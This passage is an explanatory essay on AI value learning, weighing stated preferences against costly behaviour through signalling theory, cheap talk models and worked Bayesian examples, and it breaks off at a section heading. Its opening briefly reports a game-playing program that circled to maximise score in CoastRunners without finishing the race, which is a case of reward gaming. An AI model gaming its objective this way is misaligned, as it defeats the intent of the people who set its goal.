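# Should value learning weight costly behaviour above stated preference?

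## Value learning and the conflict between what people say and what they do

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from evidence such as words, ratings and actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the phrase "value learning problem" to the researcher Nate Soares. The alternative is for a programmer to write the goal down in advance, but written goals easily go wrong. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) describes a program that engineers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. What a person wants from life is much harder to write down than the goal of a boat race, so researchers try to have the system learn it from people.

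The field has been vague about what the system should learn. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and made a similar complaint about definitions of value alignment itself. This vagueness does little harm as long as people do what they say. But when someone says that one thing matters most and gives up a great deal for another, an instruction to "learn the person's preferences" doesn't specify which preference to learn.

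### Words and actions as evidence

The two main kinds of evidence are reports and behaviour. Reports include instructions, answers to questions, ratings and comparisons. Most developers of large language models rely on comparisons, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

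In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out that a rater's choice between answers shows neither why the rater preferred one nor how strongly. Longer reports carry more information, but they need interpreting too. The two researchers analysed statements by 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. The statements averaged 40 words, and the researchers treat them as "top of mind" answers rather than settled convictions.

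The rater's pick fits better with stated preferences than with behaviour, because the rater is answering a question about which text is better and normally loses nothing by picking either. Some writers would class it as behaviour because it is a kind of choice, and Smart and colleagues trace the whole method back to the economic theory of revealed preference.

Value learning systems can learn from behaviour through inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives outcomes a numerical score, and the system searches for the actions that score highest. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes someone's actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. The usual versions assume that the person acts nearly optimally. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a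 Learning Agent*, object that people are often still finding out what they like. Their example is a film recommender whose user tries a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. A system that treats each early choice as a considered preference will misjudge what she likes.

Companies now want their assistants to use both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) argues that models must go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new guidance covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of someone's preferences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's assistant Claude to attend to a user's immediate request,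 the goal behind it and any unspoken standards, as well as the user's autonomy and long-term wellbeing. An assistant with access to months of someone's messages, calendar entries and purchases will eventually find that the messages and purchases conflict.

### Four things a person might be said to want

A stated preference is what a person says they want, in answer to a question or as an instruction. A revealed preference is the ranking of options that would explain the person's actual choices. A person's interests are what would actually be good for them by their own standards. Reflective endorsement is the person's approval of a desire or choice after informed and unhurried thought.

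Before the 1980s, according to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists broadly agreed that people have complete and consistent preferences, that choices reveal these preferences, and that these preferences measure welfare. Behavioural experiments then found systematic inconsistencies that nobody could plausibly count as part of welfare. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, therefore distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", meaning the person's actual interests. They expect the two to diverge most when people choose passively, when the problem is complex, when people have little experience, when a seller has tried to influence them, and when the costs and benefits come at different times. Gabriel uses "interest" more objectively, to mean whatever is best for someone, but the narrower sense, tied to the person's own concerns, is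 the one that matters for value learning here.

All four can differ in a single decision. Suppose a nurse of 35 has to settle what share of her pay goes into her pension:

- In a staff survey she says 15%, a figure she once heard on the radio. That is her stated preference.
- Her payslip shows 3%, the rate her employer set when she joined, which she has never changed. Read as a choice, it reveals a preference for 3% over every other rate on offer.
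- One weekend she goes through her bills with an adviser, sleeps on it and settles on 10%, which would pay for a modest old age without leaving her children short now. That is what she endorses on reflection.
- Neither she nor the adviser knows that she has an illness that will end her working life at 55. Given that fact and her own concerns for her old age and her children, 12% would serve her best. That is where her interests lie.

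She took her time and was well informed, but she still missed a fact, so what she endorses on reflection can differ from what is in her interests. An observer sees only her survey answer and her payslip. Finding out what she would endorse takes a weekend and an adviser, and her interests still have to be inferred from everything else.

People often say one thing and do another, a pattern social psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the workers who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces work on the gap back to 1934. Li adds that the gap need not mean that what people said was false, because their circumstances may constrain what they do, or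 they may be trading one value off against another.

A designer who picks a learning method also picks one of these targets, perhaps without noticing. Inverse reinforcement learning aims at revealed preferences, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), while methods that try to correct for a person's biases aim at informed preferences, or what the person would want if rational and well informed.

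### What makes behaviour costly

Behaviour is costly when the person knowingly gives up money, time, effort, comfort, safety or another option they want in order to do it. The nurse's 3% does not qualify because, although the money leaves her pay every month, she never weighed it against anything. Cancelling the family's summer holiday to pay in 10% would qualify.

The word "knowingly" in the definition excludes many payments. Beshears and colleagues discuss data in which new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. People who valued paying late would keep doing it. Most of these cardholders had not yet learned to manage the account, so their fees are weak evidence of what they want. The definition also makes how costly a behaviour is depend on the person. Giving up a free evening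 is a sacrifice for someone who had plans for it, but not much of one for someone who had none.

Frequent behaviour is easily mistaken for costly behaviour. A man may open a news app forty times a day and fly home once a year to visit his mother's grave, and a system that counts actions will infer that he values the news more. Clicks are the standard example because they are plentiful and take almost no effort. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it and without the click reflecting their values.

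How strongly someone feels is a separate fact about them, and it doesn't measure what they would give up. A person can fume for a week about a parking fine but refuse to spend an afternoon contesting it. Another can send a tenth of her salary to her sister every month and feel nothing in particular when she does.

Time spent by default is the most misleading, because hours look like a cost even when nobody chose to spend them. If a streaming service starts the next episode automatically, three hours of viewing may involve one decision or none. Beshears and colleagues report a similar problem in pension saving, at four companies that changed what happened to new staff who did nothing. Six months after starting work, between 25% and 43% were in the savings plan when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when they were enrolled automatically. If these figures measured preferences,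 a change in the paperwork would have reversed what most workers wanted. One firm removed the default and told new employees to decide within 30 days. About 95% did, and enrolment was between the other two results, slightly closer to the automatic one. Even then, ticking a box shows only that a person made a decision, and how much it cost them depends on what else they needed the money for.

### Evidence and authority

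Whether value learning should weight costly behaviour above stated preference involves two questions. The first is whether a sacrifice tells an observer more about someone's interests than a statement does. The second is which of the two an assistant should act on when they conflict. Observation and experiment can answer the first question, at least in part, but they are not enough to answer the second. Gabriel makes this point against revealed preferences, arguing that it is unclear why they should have any "weight or authority" over what an AI system does, given how often people choose badly through ignorance or addiction.

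The best evidence of what a person wants or needs doesn't always determine what should be done. A doctor may know better than the patient which treatment would serve him, but as Beshears and colleagues note, the doctor's authority is only delegated and the patient is free to ignore the advice. Askell and colleagues take a similar view of small matters, saying that if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns and should then fix it the user's way. In other cases behaviour is binding even though a statement is better evidence. A supermarket charges for what is in the basket, even when the shopping list was the better guide to what the customer wanted.

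In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, with real money at stake, and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new choices, which an agent tried to predict. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% correctly with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions and 74% with the earlier choices. As few as two well-chosen earlier choices worked as well as the instructions. The way people wrote their instructions seems to have limited the agent's accuracy, since it reached 73% with descriptions that the model itself wrote from the same earlier choices.

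This result modestly favours behaviour as evidence, but it depends on Ellis and Huang's choice to score both sources by how well they predicted further choices. That standard is reasonable for small lotteries. For a habit that a person regrets, past behaviour would predict future behaviour very well but prove nothing about the person's interests. Ellis and Huang concede that when people give extra weight to immediate outcomes, their true preferences may be unclear and there is no obvious standard to score against.

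When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude, given both, followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models. Letting participants choose which source would guide an agent acting for them did not help accuracy much. Where one source was better, 56% picked it, which is statistically no better than chance.

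Economists have traditionally settled both questions in favour of behaviour because they regard self-reports as cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Beshears and colleagues would give self-reports some weight, and want a model of a person to explain both what the person says and what they do. Their figures on American smokers show why the contrast between talk and costly behaviour can be too simple. About 70% said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to quit. Smokers spend money on cigarettes, but going a day without them is also hard, so there was costly behaviour on both sides.

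### Three cases

The conflict takes different forms in the following three cases, all invented.

The first is a carer who ran the finance department of a shipping company until her father had a stroke. Her brother lives abroad and did not offer to help, so she resigned and moved back to her father's town. She has looked after him for two years, living on her savings and some part-time bookkeeping, and has turned down one offer to return. Yet she tells her friends that her career comes first, and she says the same to her AI assistant when she asks it to plan the coming year. The assistant would start the plan with job applications and a list of nursing homes if it went by her words, but with a stairlift for her father if it went by what she has given up.

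The second is a gambler, a delivery driver who bets on football from his phone. In eighteen months he has lost the $40,000 he had saved towards a flat, sold his motorbike and borrowed from his sister. He knew the size of each stake when he placed it. He often says he wants to stop, usually on a Sunday. One Saturday afternoon he tells his assistant to move his last $600 into the betting account.

The third is a would-be novelist who works in an insurance office. He says that writing matters more to him than anything else, and he can describe the plot of his book in detail. He lives alone and has most evenings free, but in twenty years he has not written a page. He spends the evenings watching one episode of television after another. He has given up nothing for the novel and, as far as anyone can tell, nothing for the television either. He asks his assistant to keep two hours free for writing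 every evening and to remind him when they start. He dismisses the first four reminders, and the assistant has to decide whether to send a fifth.

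## When a cost makes an action credible

Economists and biologists have spent some fifty years working out when a cost makes an action credible. They found that an observer can infer little from the size of a cost without knowing who else would have accepted it. The carer gave up a career and the would-be novelist gave up nothing, but that difference alone doesn't justify believing her actions and discounting his words.

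### Spence's signalling model

In the early 1970s the economist Michael Spence asked how an employer can pick out productive workers when every applicant claims to be productive. He answered that education can identify them, even if it teaches them nothing useful, as long as productive people find it easier to get than less productive people do.

*Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) sets out the general model. A sender knows something about herself, called her type, that a receiver does not. The receiver starts with a probability for each type, revises those probabilities after seeing what the sender does, and then responds in a way that affects them both. For example, the owner of a sound used car can offer a long warranty more cheaply than the owner of a bad one, because the sound car will need fewer repairs.

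Suppose a charity wants organisers who care about its cause. It offers a paid post to every applicant who volunteers on four Saturdays. The post is worth 8 to any applicant. The Saturdays cost 4 to people who care about the cause, because they get some satisfaction from the work, and 12 to people who don't. An applicant who cares ends up 4 ahead by volunteering, while one who doesn't would end up 4 behind, so only those who care volunteer. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the types behave differently and nobody would gain by changing what they do.

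If the charity raises the salary until the post is worth 13, people who care gain 9 by volunteering and people who don't care gain 1. Everyone now volunteers, which economists call pooling, so the charity can't tell from attendance who cares, even though volunteering costs each person as much as before. Only a reward between 4 and 12 separates the two groups, so an observer needs to know what people stood to gain from a sacrifice as well as what it cost them.

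This assumes that the charity keeps paying 13 to every volunteer. A charity that noticed the problem would offer less, and some of the people who don't care would drop out. Suppose half the applicants care, and the charity pays 13 multiplied by the share of volunteers who care. The reward then settles at 12, and everyone who cares volunteers, along with one in twelve of the rest. Kreps and Sobel allow for mixed outcomes like this, in which the signal is informative but imperfect.

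Separation usually rests on what economists call the single-crossing condition. Write U(t, m) for the payoff, before any reward, that a person of type t gets from sending an amount m of the signal. This payoff falls as m rises. Now compare a person of type t with a person of a higher type t′, and suppose that each moves from an amount m to a larger amount m′. The condition is that the move costs the person of higher type less:

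U(t′, m) − U(t′, m′) < U(t, m) − U(t, m′).

An extra reward just large enough to persuade a person of lower type to do more is therefore more than enough for a person of higher type. In the charity's case, each Saturday costs 1 to people who care and 3 to people who don't, so an extra reward of 3 for a fifth Saturday would leave people who don't care no better off, but people who care would gain 2. The name "single crossing" comes from a graph of signal against reward. For each type, a curve joins the combinations that a person of that type finds equally good, and the curves for two types can cross only once.

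Kreps and Sobel show that when the condition holds, people of the higher type never send less of the signal than people of the lower type, though they may send the same amount. Whether they send more depends partly on how the receiver would interpret an action that nobody currently takes. If the charity would think no better of someone who volunteered for a fifth Saturday, nobody has a reason to try it.

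### One price for everyone

The charity could tell who cared because the Saturdays were harder for those who didn't. With preferences, an action often costs everyone the same but benefits some people more. Suppose it costs everyone 6 and is worth 8 to people who care and 3 to the rest. People who care gain 2 by acting and the others would lose 3, so only those who care act. Any cost between 3 and 8 would separate the two groups in this way. Everyone would act if the cost were 2, and no one would if it were 9.

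Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues give a biological example in *Honest signalling made simple*. Nestlings beg their parents for food, and the noise may attract predators, which endangers hungry and well-fed chicks alike. Food is worth more to a hungry chick, so a well-fed chick that begged as hard would run a risk greater than the extra food was worth to it.

The carer's resignation fits this version. Any colleague on her salary would have lost about as much income by leaving. If most of them would have kept the job in her situation, her resignation suggests that she values caring for her father more than they would value caring for theirs.

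But the same sum of money often matters more to one person than to another. A colleague with a large inheritance might feel the lost salary as a cost of only 2, so she would resign even if caring for her father were worth just 3 to her. A colleague with debts might feel the same loss as a cost of 10 and stay in the job, although caring for her father was worth 8 to her. An observer who judged their devotion by whether they resigned would wrongly conclude that the richer daughter was more devoted.

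### The dispute over handicaps

Biologists faced the same problem in explaining the peacock's tail. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that such a tail is a believable sign of a male's quality because it endangers him, and a weak male could not bear the risk. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, recount that Zahavi later argued that signals had to be wasteful, and that this "handicap principle" explained every kind of signal. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model supporting it.

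In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) supposed that males vary in a quality, *q*, that females cannot see. Females estimate it from the male's level of display, *a*, and a higher estimate brings him more mates. In one worked example, a male's chance of survival is *q* raised to the power *a*. Raising *a* from 1 to 2 cuts survival from 0.8 to 0.64 for a male of quality 0.8, a loss of a fifth, and from 0.4 to 0.16 for a male of quality 0.4, a loss of three-fifths. At equilibrium, higher-quality males display more, and females judge their quality correctly.

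Grafen concluded that Zahavi was right, and that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap. He wrote that display could work only if it had a cost and that cost differed between good and bad males. According to Penn and Számadó, later researchers concentrated on measuring how costly honest signals were, and very few tried to test Grafen's model.

Penn and Számadó reject the handicap principle. The signals in Grafen's model are both honest and costly, but that doesn't mean they are honest because they are costly. Each male in the model displays only up to the point where the cost of a little more would equal the benefit, so he wastes nothing. A weak male doesn't match a strong one's display, because the extra cost to him would exceed the benefit of the extra mates.

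Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, turned this objection into a general result. They combined the sender's benefit with a trade-off function and worked out what shape that function must have near an honest equilibrium. Its slope and curvature must ensure that senders do worse by signalling slightly more or slightly less than the honest amount. Its height at the honest amount is the cost to honest senders, which can be positive, zero or negative. In the charity's case, people who care might enjoy the Saturdays so much that volunteering costs them −1. It still costs everyone else 12, so a reward of 8 separates the groups as well as before.

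Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly assigned some of them to be high-quality or low-quality senders, who hoped to get a resource worth 1,200 forints from a receiver. The receiver did well by giving it to a high-quality sender or withholding it from a low-quality one. Depending on the treatment, high-quality senders paid 100 forints to send the stronger of two signals, sent it free or received 100 for sending it. The extra cost of choosing the strong signal over the weak one also varied between treatments, and was either zero for everyone, 1,500 forints for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones.

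Only the last arrangement makes the strong signal worth sending for high-quality senders alone. These differences in trade-offs affected the signals' reliability much more than the price honest senders paid did. With the last arrangement, honesty was very high even when high-quality senders received money for signalling. However, the students always knew their own type because the computer told them.

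Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, extend the argument to deception. If senders of different quality face the same trade-off, they will behave the same way and a receiver cannot tell them apart. The paper also predicts dishonesty from animals with little left to lose, and many studies, though not all, find that animals put more into display as death approaches. A human parallel would be an employee who resigns in protest a week after learning that the firm is about to make her redundant. Her resignation looks like a sacrifice, but she gives up hardly anything. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, Zachar suggests asking what other opportunities this particular person would give up to fake the signal.

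Chisausky and colleagues defend part of Zahavi's idea. They agree that the universal principle is false and that the potential cost of cheating deters cheats. For example, the facial markings of a strong paper wasp probably cost very little to grow, but other wasps attack a weak wasp that has them. Where the cost of a display rises gradually, however, honest signallers also bear a substantial cost, and Chisausky and colleagues see no reason to stop calling that a handicap. They treat low-cost and high-cost honest signals as two ends of one scale.

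The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the handicap idea is worth keeping as one explanation among several. Either way, an assistant learning people's values would be measuring the wrong thing if it ranked their sacrifices by size, because it would also need to estimate whether someone with different values would have made the same sacrifice.

### Free messages and shared interests

If honesty doesn't require a cost, statements that cost nothing may be honest too. Számadó and Penn, discussing an experiment on birds, report that costs kept signals honest when sender and receiver had conflicting interests but had no effect on honesty when their interests were shared. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, likewise regards signals as fairly simple when both parties want to communicate accurately.

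Talk can be credible even when it costs the speaker nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company called Rayco that is hiring a woman called Sally. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco has to choose between giving her a demanding job and an undemanding one. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, which would bore her. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Rayco also wants the job to match her ability, so Sally has no reason to lie about it and Rayco can believe her.

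If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally gets 2 from it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco will learn nothing from her claim.

Many real conversations fall between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will in effect report only a range, and that messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. She wants Rayco to believe it is 10 points higher than it is, and she dislikes missing that target in either direction. Rayco can't trust an exact figure from her, because she would inflate it.

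Rayco can trust her to say whether her ability is below 30 or above it. It will then assume the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If her true ability is 25, she would like Rayco to believe it is 35. Since 35 is closer to 15 than to 65, she does best by admitting that she is below 30. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, Rayco could learn nothing from what she said.

Farrell and Rabin add that a listener can always rationally ignore talk. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she may as well babble, and if she babbles, Rayco is right to ignore her. They call this outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. A value learning system that threw out every stated preference as cheap talk would produce much the same absurd outcome.

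### Instructing one's own assistant

A person talking to their own assistant usually has as little reason to lie as Sally does when she and Rayco both want the job to fit. If the novelist lies about wanting his evenings free, he gets a calendar he doesn't want. Cheap talk theory therefore gives little support to economists' traditional suspicion of self-reports in this setting.

People sometimes have reasons to mislead an assistant. Someone may call a task urgent to get it done sooner, or exaggerate how carefully they have considered a request the assistant is reluctant to fulfil. People may also be less candid if an employer or a spouse can read the conversation, or if the company behind the assistant makes money by steering them. An assistant should expect some exaggeration in these cases, though the statements can still be informative.

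Self-knowledge is a bigger problem. The sender in Kreps and Sobel's model knows her type, and Sally knows her ability. Shared interests remove the motive to lie, but people can still be wrong about themselves. With Farrell and Rabin's payoffs, Rayco loses three times as much by giving a low-ability Sally the demanding job as by giving a high-ability Sally the undemanding one. If both abilities were initially equally likely, Rayco should act on her claim to high ability only if she judges herself correctly more than three-quarters of the time. The carer may sincerely tell her assistant that her career comes first, yet be describing the person she was two years ago.

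Costly behaviour may have an advantage here, because the assistant could learn something from it that the carer could not put into words. Számadó and colleagues point out that a male animal need not consciously know his own quality to signal it honestly, because his signal only has to depend on his condition. In the same way, the carer's decision to turn down a job might depend on an attachment to her father that she has never expressed.

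The analogy is imperfect because natural selection can tie a bird's display to its condition over many generations, but nothing comparable ties a person's sacrifices to their interests. The carer may have turned the job down out of guilt, or because she wrongly believed that her father could not manage without her. Her refusal would then be evidence mainly of her guilt or mistake, and much weaker evidence that staying was good for her.

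### Sacrifices made to be seen

Spence's job applicants choose their education partly to influence employers, whose response brings them the benefit. The gambler, by contrast, bets alone on his phone, and whatever he hopes to get comes from the bet itself. An observer who learns of a private choice can still draw conclusions from its cost, as when everyone pays 6 and only those who care get 8 back. The observer doesn't have to ask what the person gained by being believed, because the person wasn't trying to impress anyone.

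People buy many things partly for their own enjoyment and partly for show. Penn and Számadó note that Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption, or spending to display wealth, came before both Spence's model and Zahavi's. Econlib's *Michael Spence* lists clothes, watches, cars and beer as everyday signals. Suppose two people each buy a watch at a cost of 6. The first is fascinated by watchmaking and would value the watch at 8 even if nobody else ever saw it. The second gets 3 from wearing it and 5 from the impression it makes. Both gain 2. An assistant that saw only the receipts and inferred a love of watchmaking would be right only about the first buyer. It might then recommend a book about clockwork to the second, who would rather have something else that impresses people, such as a window table at an expensive restaurant.

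His sacrifice is real and is good evidence that he wants people to see him with the watch, since he would not pay 6 to wear it in an empty house. His gain also depends on the high price. If the price fell to 2, almost anyone could afford the watch, so it would no longer impress people, and he would be left with a benefit of 3 and a gain of only 1, whereas the enthusiast's gain would rise from 2 to 6. A wish for other people's esteem may be among the man's real interests, but to serve it, a system has to recognise it as a wish for esteem.

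The carer may have an audience too. If the neighbours in her father's town admire her for staying, their admiration may be part of her reward. An assistant that gives weight to sacrifices could become another audience. But she tells her friends that her career comes first, which would be odd if she wanted credit for being a devoted daughter.

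## How to estimate what someone values from what they give up

If an observer can estimate the probability that people with different values would make the same sacrifice, they can calculate how much the sacrifice reveals about the person who made it. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that this person never chooses badly.

### Upper and lower limits

Suppose a person can get something, A, by giving up an amount *c*, and A is worth *v* to them in the same units. Accepting leaves them better off by *v* − *c* than refusing. A consistent chooser accepts only if *v* − *c* is at least zero, so acceptance shows that *v* is at least *c*. Similarly, refusing to give up an amount *d* for A shows that *v* is at most *d*. If a woman will drive 40 minutes to hear a choir but not 90, the concert is worth between 40 and 90 minutes of driving to her.

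A rater gives up nothing by picking one answer over another, so the pick doesn't show how strong the preference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people show the strength on a slider, and in two user studies this seemed to help a robot learn their preferences. However, people also give up nothing by moving a slider, so its position is still a kind of stated preference.

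Even babies seem to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), 24 babies watched a cartoon character that jumped a low barrier to reach one companion but refused to jump a medium one. To reach another companion, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It reached each companion equally often, and every jump took the same time. The babies then watched the character approach each companion in turn, with no barriers in the way. Babies tend to look longer at events they don't expect. These babies looked for 28 seconds on average when the character chose the companion it had made less effort to reach, and for 22 seconds when it chose the other.

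Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and then with gaps in the ground, and the results were similar. There were 80 infants in all. Liu and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a character's utility is the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there, and an observer infers the reward from the character's actions. Simpler models that tracked only costs or only rewards could not account for all the findings.

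Later experiments suggest that the ability is limited at that age. In *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?*, Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) found that ten-month-olds did not expect a character that had always gone for a banana to prefer three bananas to one, and did not reliably expect it to take the banana behind the lower of two walls. In *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024) found that infants of 14 to 16 months looked more at the nearer of two balls, as if expecting the character to go there, but only one of the two planned analyses supported that reading.

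Older children can consider both preference and effort when interpreting someone's choices. Schlingloff and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five-year-olds saw someone take a cracker over a cookie when both were equally far away, but take the cookie when it was closer. The children inferred that the person liked crackers more, but not enough to go to much extra trouble for them.

These experiments show that people start very early in life to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they make to reach it. They don't show that the inference is always right, since the cartoon character could see each barrier before it jumped and nothing forced it to jump.

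### Allowing for inconsistent choices

Real people sometimes refuse things they would have enjoyed and accept things they wouldn't. Researchers who build systems to learn from behaviour therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not every time. In the standard model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*β* × reward), where *β* measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Accepting A has a reward of *v* − *c* and refusing it has a reward of 0. With *β* set to 1, the model becomes the logistic choice rule:

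P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*v* − *c*))).

Someone who would gain nothing by accepting does so half the time, while someone who would gain 1 accepts 73% of the time and someone who would gain 4 accepts 98% of the time. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), setting *β* to zero makes choices completely random, and letting it grow without limit makes the person always choose the best option. In that limit, acceptance again proves that *v* is at least *c*.

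In this example with invented numbers, an assistant wants to know how much an online game matters to a user. The value *v* of an evening's play to him is either 10 or 2, and the assistant initially thinks these equally likely. One evening he plays instead of going to a friend's birthday dinner, which was worth 6 to him. Under the logistic rule, the probability that he would do this is 98.2% if *v* is 10 and 1.8% if *v* is 2. His choice is therefore about 55 times as likely if *v* is 10 (the likelihood ratio), so the assistant should now be 98% sure that *v* is 10.

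Playing on an evening when he has nothing else to do is much weaker evidence. He would almost certainly play if *v* were 10, but there is an 88% chance he would play even if it were 2. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, which raises the assistant's confidence from 50% to only 53%.

Suppose he also says that the game matters a lot to him. If 90% of people who care about it would say so, and 60% of those who don't, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would on its own raise the assistant's confidence to 60%. That is better evidence than playing when he gives up nothing to do so, but much worse than missing the dinner, because so many people who don't care would say the same. If only 2% of them did, the ratio would be 45, and his statement would be nearly as informative as missing the dinner.

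The figure of 55 also depends on how consistent he is. If *β* were a half rather than 1, missing the dinner would have a likelihood ratio of only about 7.4. An assistant can't infer *β* from his choices alone, because a small difference in value that he notices clearly can produce the same choices as a large one that he barely notices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that comparisons reveal only attention multiplied by the difference in value. When people choose each of two options about half the time, the options may be equally good, or the difference may be hard to see.

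Uneven attention can make a system rank options in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, option A is better than option B, and in every pair people usually choose the better option. But they attend ten times as closely when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C, so the standard model ranks B above A. An assistant could make the same mistake about someone who thinks hard before spending money but hardly at all before giving up an evening.

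### When a craving could explain the sacrifice

Now suppose the user plays instead of going to a job interview worth 20. Under the logistic rule, someone who values the game at 2 would do this about once in 66 million opportunities, which is much too rare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that random noise of this kind can't account for all the ways people fail to act in their own best interests.

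Suppose instead that a craving, an urge that overrides his judgement, makes him play 30% of the time whatever *v* is. The rest of the time he follows the logistic rule:

P(accept) = 0.3 + 0.7/(1 + exp(−(*v* − *c*))).

The chance that he misses the dinner is now 98.7% if *v* is 10 and 31.3% if it is 2, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 55 to about 3.2. For the interview, both chances are almost exactly 30% and the ratio is about 1, so the assistant learns almost nothing about how much the game is worth to him if he misses it. The assistant does learn that he was almost certainly acting on a craving.

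| Cost he accepts | Likelihood ratio without cravings | Likelihood ratio with cravings | Chance that *v* is 10, with cravings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 4 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 6 | 55 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 10 | 1,490 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 14 | 2,930 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 20 | 2,980 | 1.00 | 50% |

When we allow for cravings, a larger sacrifice is stronger evidence that he cares about the game only up to a size of about 6.5, after which the evidence weakens. A small sacrifice is weak evidence because he would make it even if he cared little about the game. A very large one is also weak evidence, since however much he cared, he would make it only if he had a craving. Above about 11, his statement is better evidence than his sacrifice.

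The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.3, because someone who cares little still plays at least 30% of the time. Rarer cravings raise this limit, but the ratio still falls when the cost is high enough. If cravings occurred only 1% of the time, the ratio would reach about 71 at a cost of 8.5 but would be close to 1 at a cost of 20.

But if the user goes to the dinner, he can't have been acting on a craving to play, so the evidence is as strong as it was before. He is about 55 times as likely to go if the game is worth 2 to him as if it is worth 10.

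In other fields, evidence that seems overwhelming can become less convincing for the same reason. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine testing a Roman pot to find out whether it came from Britain or Italy. The test looks for a trace element in the clay and is wrong 30% of the time. But in 1% of pots, the maker added the element, so the test comes out positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five, further positives make it less likely, because they suggest that the maker added the element.

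Repeated sacrifices raise a similar problem. Suppose the user misses five dinners. If cravings occur independently each time, the ratios multiply to about 300. But if 30% of players have a permanent craving and the rest have none, five missed dinners give a ratio of only about 3.1, slightly less than the ratio for one. The assistant would need to know whether cravings are independent or permanent before treating a long record of sacrifice as strong evidence.

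Designers of learning systems have long allowed for errors that don't disappear when the stakes are high. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained systems on people's comparisons of short video clips, and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Half of those random answers would be right, so people choose the worse clip at least 5% of the time, and no single answer can have a likelihood ratio above 19 (95 to 5). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose 10%, and estimates the figure from data instead. Estimating how often cravings cause someone's sacrifices may be harder, because cravings, unlike random answers, always push towards the same choice.

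### What the rise and fall depends on

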